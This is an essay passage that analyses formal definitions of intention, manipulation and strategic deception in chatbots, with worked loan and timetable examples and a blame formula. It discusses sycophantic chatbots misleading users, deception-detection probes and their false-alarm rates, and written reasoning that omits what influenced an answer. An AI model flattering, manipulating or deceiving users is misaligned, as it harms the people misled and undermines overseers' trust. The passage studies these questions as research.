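$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\big]$$

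and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last condition keeps out side effects.

This formula uses only the system's options, its utility and its own model of the listener. A guarantee that the system never intends a bad outcome therefore doesn't need the condition "for every $h \in H$". Constructing a listener for whom a harmless reply causes harm can't make the system aim at that harm. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world, so a chatbot whose model doesn't link train times to loans can't intend the loan.

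The guarantee still has to hold after every conversation, because a user might type something that gives the chatbot a bad aim. But some policies can meet it, such as one that always tries to inform people.

Ward's group built on the approach in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). On their account, an agent intends an *action* if it performs the action, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to do better. It intends to affect a *variable*, such as whether someone borrows, if some alternative would be at least as good with that variable held fixed. It intends a particular *value* of the variable if it also considers that value possible and prefers no other possible value.

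Suppose a timetable chatbot scores 10 points if the man learns the time and loses 1 point for writing a reply. A lender's chatbot scores 50 points if a woman takes out a loan and also loses 1 point for writing a reply. It predicts that telling her "most borrowers like you repay without trouble" will raise her chance of borrowing from 10% to 30%.

| Chatbot | Expected score for replying | Expected score for silence | Outcome held fixed | Score for silence then | Is the outcome an aim? |
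|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 9 | 0 | Whether he knows the time | 10 | Yes |
| Timetable | 9 | 0 | Whether he borrows | 0 | No |
| Lender's | 14 | 5 | Whether she borrows | 15 | Yes |

The two definitions treat lucky outcomes differently. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation system that scores when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its highest score through no action of its own. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends the user to "watch" only in the case where she falls asleep, because that is the best result it considers possible. Under the newer one, it intends her to watch only when its choice of video determines whether she does. Likewise, the lender's chatbot doesn't intentionally cause the loans of people who would have borrowed anyway.

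The result can also depend on which alternative an action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with a chosen set of other actions, and give the example of a man who takes one job rather than another. To apply this to a chatbot, suppose it gains 5 points for a loan application and 3 for a thumbs-up, and sending any reply loses it 1. A flattering reply brings both and scores 7, while an honest reply brings only the application and scores 4. The flattering chatbot aims at both the application and the thumbs-up if its reply is compared with silence, but only at the thumbs-up if it is compared with the honest reply. So an engineer who wants to know whether the chatbot is trying to sell loans has to choose a baseline here too.

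### Harm without an aim

In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He knew the car would burn, but he didn't intend it, because he would have lit the fire whether or not the car was there. Lawyers call intent in this narrow sense *direct intent*. *Indirect intent* also includes the almost certain side effects of what somebody directly intends.

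A chatbot could predict that its flattery will ruin a borrower and still pass a direct-intent test. If it scores points only for a thumbs-up, her ruin is a side effect, as in the example of Alice's car. Even if her ruin were guaranteed after an honest reply, that reply would score no better, because it still wouldn't get the thumbs-up.

The simulated sycophantic chatbot that Chandra and colleagues studied doesn't need to predict anything. It would pick the same flattering fact if the user's final belief were already settled, so it isn't trying to convince her. A guarantee against bad aims permits this chatbot, which is a serious weakness given how many simulated users it misled.

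One could reply that the user's growing conviction is a means to the thumbs-up, and that an agent intends its means as well as its ends. Ward and colleagues accept this principle. Under it, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes.

But whether the conviction counts as a means depends on how finely the engineer describes what happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate variables, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, she intends his death. Likewise, if a model separates "she feels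 that the chatbot agrees with her" from "she becomes surer that vaccines are dangerous", the flattering chatbot intends only the feeling. If the model combines them, the chatbot intends the false belief too, even though it behaves the same way.

### Whether manipulation requires an intention

There are good reasons to think that purpose matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) considers the argument that deliberate influence is harmless if some influence is unavoidable. It replies with the case of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. A chatbot can't avoid influencing people either, but the influence it aims to have may still matter.

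Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that the words alone often don't show whether a remark is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. He therefore doubts that a program can recognise manipulation from text without knowing why the speaker chose those words.

In the philosopher Robert Noggle's influential account, as Klenk describes it, manipulation requires an intention to trick someone into violating a norm of belief, desire or emotion. A scammer who poses as a relative in a text message has this intention, because he wants his victim to believe something false.

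Klenk thinks this account misses two kinds of manipulation by machines. In the first, people use software carelessly. For example, a shop owner may let a program test several versions of a web page and automatically adopt the one that sells most. If that version uses a dishonest design, the shop manipulates its customers even though the owner never meant to trick anyone. In the second, a system manipulates people through its own automated behaviour and either has no intentions or has ones that nobody can discern.

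Klenk instead proposes that manipulation is influence that aims to be effective but whose method isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. On this view, a fraudster is someone who will use whatever works. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Klenk called this attitude "careless". He later preferred "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care and are careless only about giving good reasons. *Interpersonal Manipulation* likewise describes manipulators as negligent about revealing reasons, which allows for unintentional manipulation. Carroll and colleagues report a similar view from Marcia Baron, that a manipulator must intend to achieve something and be reckless about how, but need not be aware of any intent to manipulate.

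This account counts the flattering chatbot as manipulative. Klenk allows that a feature of a machine can have a *function* instead of an intention, as a "watch next video" button has the function of keeping people watching. If training made a chatbot agree with users because agreement earns good ratings, then the function of its agreement isn't to reveal reasons. An engineer can conclude this without considering how every possible listener would react.

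Klenk's criterion may count too much as manipulation. Training on ratings gives many of a chatbot's habits, including its good manners and jokes, the function of pleasing people. Klenk rejects one broad definition because it would make dressing up for a job interview manipulative. The same example seems to be a problem for his own view, since a candidate wears a suit because it works. He might answer that the suit gives the interviewer a reason, by showing that the candidate takes the job seriously, but a joke is harder to defend that way.

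Accounts that drop intention have the opposite problem, because they can count accidents as manipulation. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp and colleagues describe Daniel, who suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. Another person triggered this desire in a way that bypassed his reasoning, but didn't manipulate him. Pepp and colleagues still favour an account without intentions, and try to develop one that covers manipulative algorithms but excludes cases like Daniel's. His reaction is a milder, more believable version of the man's reaction to "9:14", so any account that succeeds would also help with the constructed listener.

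### How Anthropic and OpenAI define manipulation

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes manipulation as an attempt to influence people's beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. It permits evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This definition specifies an aim and restricts the means, but doesn't require any particular effect on the listener.

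OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, puts more weight on aims. The 2025 versions tell the model never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and list psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples of steering. That rule would be hard to apply to a model that flatters users without an agenda, but the Model Spec has a separate rule against sycophancy.

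The companies' tests don't match these definitions exactly. For its 2025 models, Anthropic published results from simulated conversations that another model graded for traits such as deception and sycophancy. This kind of grading mostly covers the means a model uses. OpenAI used to measure how persuasive its models were, which is an effect, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe dangers. Neither approach directly measures what a model is aiming at.

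### Whether a chatbot has aims at all

Tarsney would regard this approach as a mistake because it depends on mental states that AI systems may not have. Other people's intentions are hard to read too, but we have an inborn talent for reading them, our own minds as a guide, and thousands of years of shared experience. None of this helps much with a language model. Tarsney thinks a model's desires and intentions look significantly harder to identify than its beliefs, since researchers are making progress on finding out what a model "really believes".

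Some researchers try to avoid the problem by requiring only that a system act *as if* it had an intention. Tarsney objects that this brings back most of the difficulty, because a system's behaviour as a whole may not resemble the pursuit of any coherent goal even when its effects on people are consistent. For instance, a chatbot might recommend loans, savings accounts and lottery tickets in no discernible pattern and still leave most of its users deeper in debt.

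More recent work offers some support for attributing aims. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann reviews 2025 arguments by Goldstein and Lederman and by Cappelen and Dever that language models have beliefs and desires because these best explain what the models do. We already say that a chatbot "understands" a question, and its behaviour is awkward to describe without such words. Critics answer that the models are too unstable to have beliefs and desires, or that they only play a character who has them.

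Thormann's own solution is to use a less demanding definition of beliefs and desires. He defines "g-beliefs" and "g-desires" as any internal states whose function is to work together to produce behaviour, so that the system tends to bring about what it g-desires if its g-beliefs are true. The states must also be separable, so that changing the g-belief while keeping the same g-desire leads to different behaviour. Even a thermostat qualifies, because it combines a measured temperature with a target, but a table doesn't, because it can't behave differently in different circumstances.

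On his definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes her to believe a false claim, g-believes that the claim is false, g-desires that she believe it, and acts as it does because it g-believes that this will make her believe it. This closely follows the usual definition of deception among humans, which is intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. A 2023 paper by Ward and others on "structural causal games" had also adopted the usual definition.

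Unlike Tarsney's, such a definition separates lies from honest mistakes. In one of Thormann's examples, Mary's phone shows the wrong date and she uses it to convince John that today is Tuesday. She is mistaken, but she isn't deceiving him. The same is true of a chatbot that sends a traveller to the wrong train because its timetable is outdated. The distinction matters for assigning blame and for predicting how the system will behave next, but the traveller misses the train either way.

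Thormann also argues that a system capable of strategic deception is more dangerous because it can adapt its deception to each listener's beliefs. That seems right for fraud but less convincing for flattery. Thormann compares some sycophancy to an opossum playing dead by reflex and does not count it as strategic deception, but a chatbot that agrees by reflex can still drive its users into delusion.

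One of his remarks points to another gap. If developers train a model to satisfy users, it might be useful for the model to g-believe that every user's ideas are brilliant. Such a model would flatter people sincerely, so it wouldn't meet the condition that the deceiver g-believes the claim is false. Training could therefore remove the deception, as defined, without reducing the flattery.

### Looking for the aim

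Engineers have to check a guarantee about aims on the system itself. That is an advantage, because they can run a model millions of times and inspect every calculation it makes, which they can't do with its users. But they can't yet reliably determine a model's aims from its behaviour or its internal states.

Ward and colleagues propose a test that uses only a system's behaviour. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was probably part of its reason for acting. They tested a program that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. The program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the right, so it had never been trying to get the coin. A version trained with coins in many places did change course.

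They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model told him to call an ambulance. When he added that an ambulance was already on the way, it answered the question about aspirin, so it had been aiming to get him an ambulance. In another trial, they instructed the model to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once he said the word but continued when he said "apple" instead.

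The test can also give absurd results. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4", because the extra sentence alerted it to the danger. A naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. An honest loan adviser could fail the test in a similar way. If we tell him that the borrower has already signed, he will stop comparing loans and start discussing repayments, although he was never trying to get her to sign.

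Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the definition based on the system's own beliefs, but only if the system always adapts optimally to changed circumstances and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. They suggest that GPT-4 roughly meets these conditions. They also admit that checking every combination of outcomes isn't feasible in practice, since even twenty possible outcomes give about a million combinations.

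An engineer can instead examine what happens inside the model. In the usual method, as Thormann describes it, researchers give a model many true and false statements, record its internal activity, and train a small program called a *probe* to identify the true statements from that activity. Other researchers have found patterns that seem to represent goals, such as an incentive to lie. Changing these patterns can change whether the model lies, which suggests that they help cause the behaviour. Philosophers still dispute whether such patterns are beliefs or intentions.

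Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, one of the groups Thormann cites, reported test results in 2025 for a probe that detects deception in a version of the language model Llama 3.3. When they set it to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies. That is impressive, but they considered it insufficient as a robust defence. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, then among a million replies the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. It might also do worse on forms of deception that weren't tested, and it detects only deception, not other aims that could be harmful.

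The reasoning that some models write before they answer can leave out what influenced the answer, even though it seems to offer a more direct view of what they aim at. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones. Written reasoning can also present a bad aim as a good one, as it did when the model that Williams and colleagues trained appealed to its users' well-being.

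A developer could instead try to build a system that has no incentive to influence people. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can't intend an outcome unless its causal model contains a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. Suppose a chatbot's only reward comes from a fact-checker who scores each reply before the user sees it. There is no path from the reply through the user's beliefs to the reward, so a chatbot whose utility depends only on the reward can't intend to change those beliefs. Carroll and colleagues describe a related method that trains the system with a deliberately wrong model, in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of the user's state.

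This is the closest an intent-based guarantee can come to a proof, and it requires no assumptions about listeners. But it covers only a system that has learned to pursue the reward it was given. The CoinRun program, for example, was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run to the right. And even a chatbot that doesn't aim to change its users' beliefs may still change them for the worse.

### How much foresight is too much

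A guarantee could address harmful side effects by holding the system responsible for what it foresees as well as for what it wants. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition by Ashton, inspired by criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from the result. The flatterer still doesn't meet the last condition, because it gains nothing from the borrower's ruin. Indirect intent would cover a flatterer that is almost certain the borrower will be ruined, but not one that puts the chance at 20%. To cover that case, the guarantee has to forbid *recklessness*, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

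A cautious system, however, gives at least a tiny probability to every outcome, including the man who borrows after reading "9:14" and the man who borrows after getting no reply. It therefore foresees some chance of harm whatever it says, and also if it says nothing. If acting despite any foreseen chance of harm counts as reckless, the guarantee again forbids everything.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to measure how much foreseen harm an agent should answer for. They compare the probability of a bad outcome after an action $a$ with its probability after an alternative $a'$, and reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

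$$\text{blame}(a) = \max_{a'}\; \max\big(0,\; \Pr[B \mid a] - \Pr[B \mid a']\big) \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an action and $N$ sets how much costs count. The larger $N$ is, the less a high cost counts as an excuse. They say the choice of $N$ is somewhat subjective.

The subtraction removes much of the problem with constructed listeners. If the chatbot assigns "9:14" and silence the same probability of setting off a loan, it isn't to blame for choosing one over the other. But the probabilities will rarely match exactly. If it assigns three in a million to "9:14" and one in a million to silence, its blame for answering is two in a million, ignoring costs. Only the reply with the lowest foreseen harm gets a blame of exactly zero, even if it helps nobody. The engineer therefore needs a threshold $\tau$ below which blame doesn't count.

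The figures below are invented, and again ignore costs.

| Reply | Foreseen extra harm compared with the safest alternative | τ = 0 | τ = 1 in 10,000 | τ = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9:14" | 2 in a million | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| "One in ten borrowers like you falls behind" | 1 in 1,000 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| "Most borrowers like you repay without trouble" | 3 in 100 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
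| An invented deadline | 30 in 100 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A threshold of 1 in 100 gives sensible verdicts here only because of the probabilities in the table, which someone has to supply. If they are the chatbot's own estimates, a developer could pass the test by keeping the chatbot uninformed. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a chatbot that has never learned that credulous people exist foresees no harm in flattering them.

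Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate this problem. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he won't hit anyone, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning about a drug. In such cases they would use the probabilities that the person *should* have had. For a chatbot, the engineer has to say how likely a competent system would consider each kind of listener. Write $D^*(h)$ for that probability, given everything the user has typed so far. Leaving costs aside, the guarantee then requires, for every alternative $a'$,

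$$\sum_h D^*(h)\,\big(\Pr_{a,h}[B] - \Pr_{a',h}[B]\big) \le \tau.$$

The engineer again needs models of humans. She no longer has to decide who belongs in the listener class, but she has to decide how much weight each listener gets. Errors in the weights matter less than errors in choosing the class. Raising the weight of the "9:14" listener from one in a billion to one in a million changes none of the verdicts at a threshold of 1 in 100, whereas a worst-case guarantee forbids every policy once enough constructed listeners are admitted to the class.

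Because the weights depend on the conversation, this guarantee also rules out the chatbot that is honest with 980 borrowers and flatters the 20 credulous ones. The chatbot can single them out only if it has evidence of who they are, and that evidence puts the foreseen harm far above the threshold. But a credulous borrower who writes like everybody else gets much less protection. If people like her make up one borrower in 200, a sentence that would ruin all of them and nobody else adds only 0.5% to the foreseen harm, so a threshold of 1% permits it.
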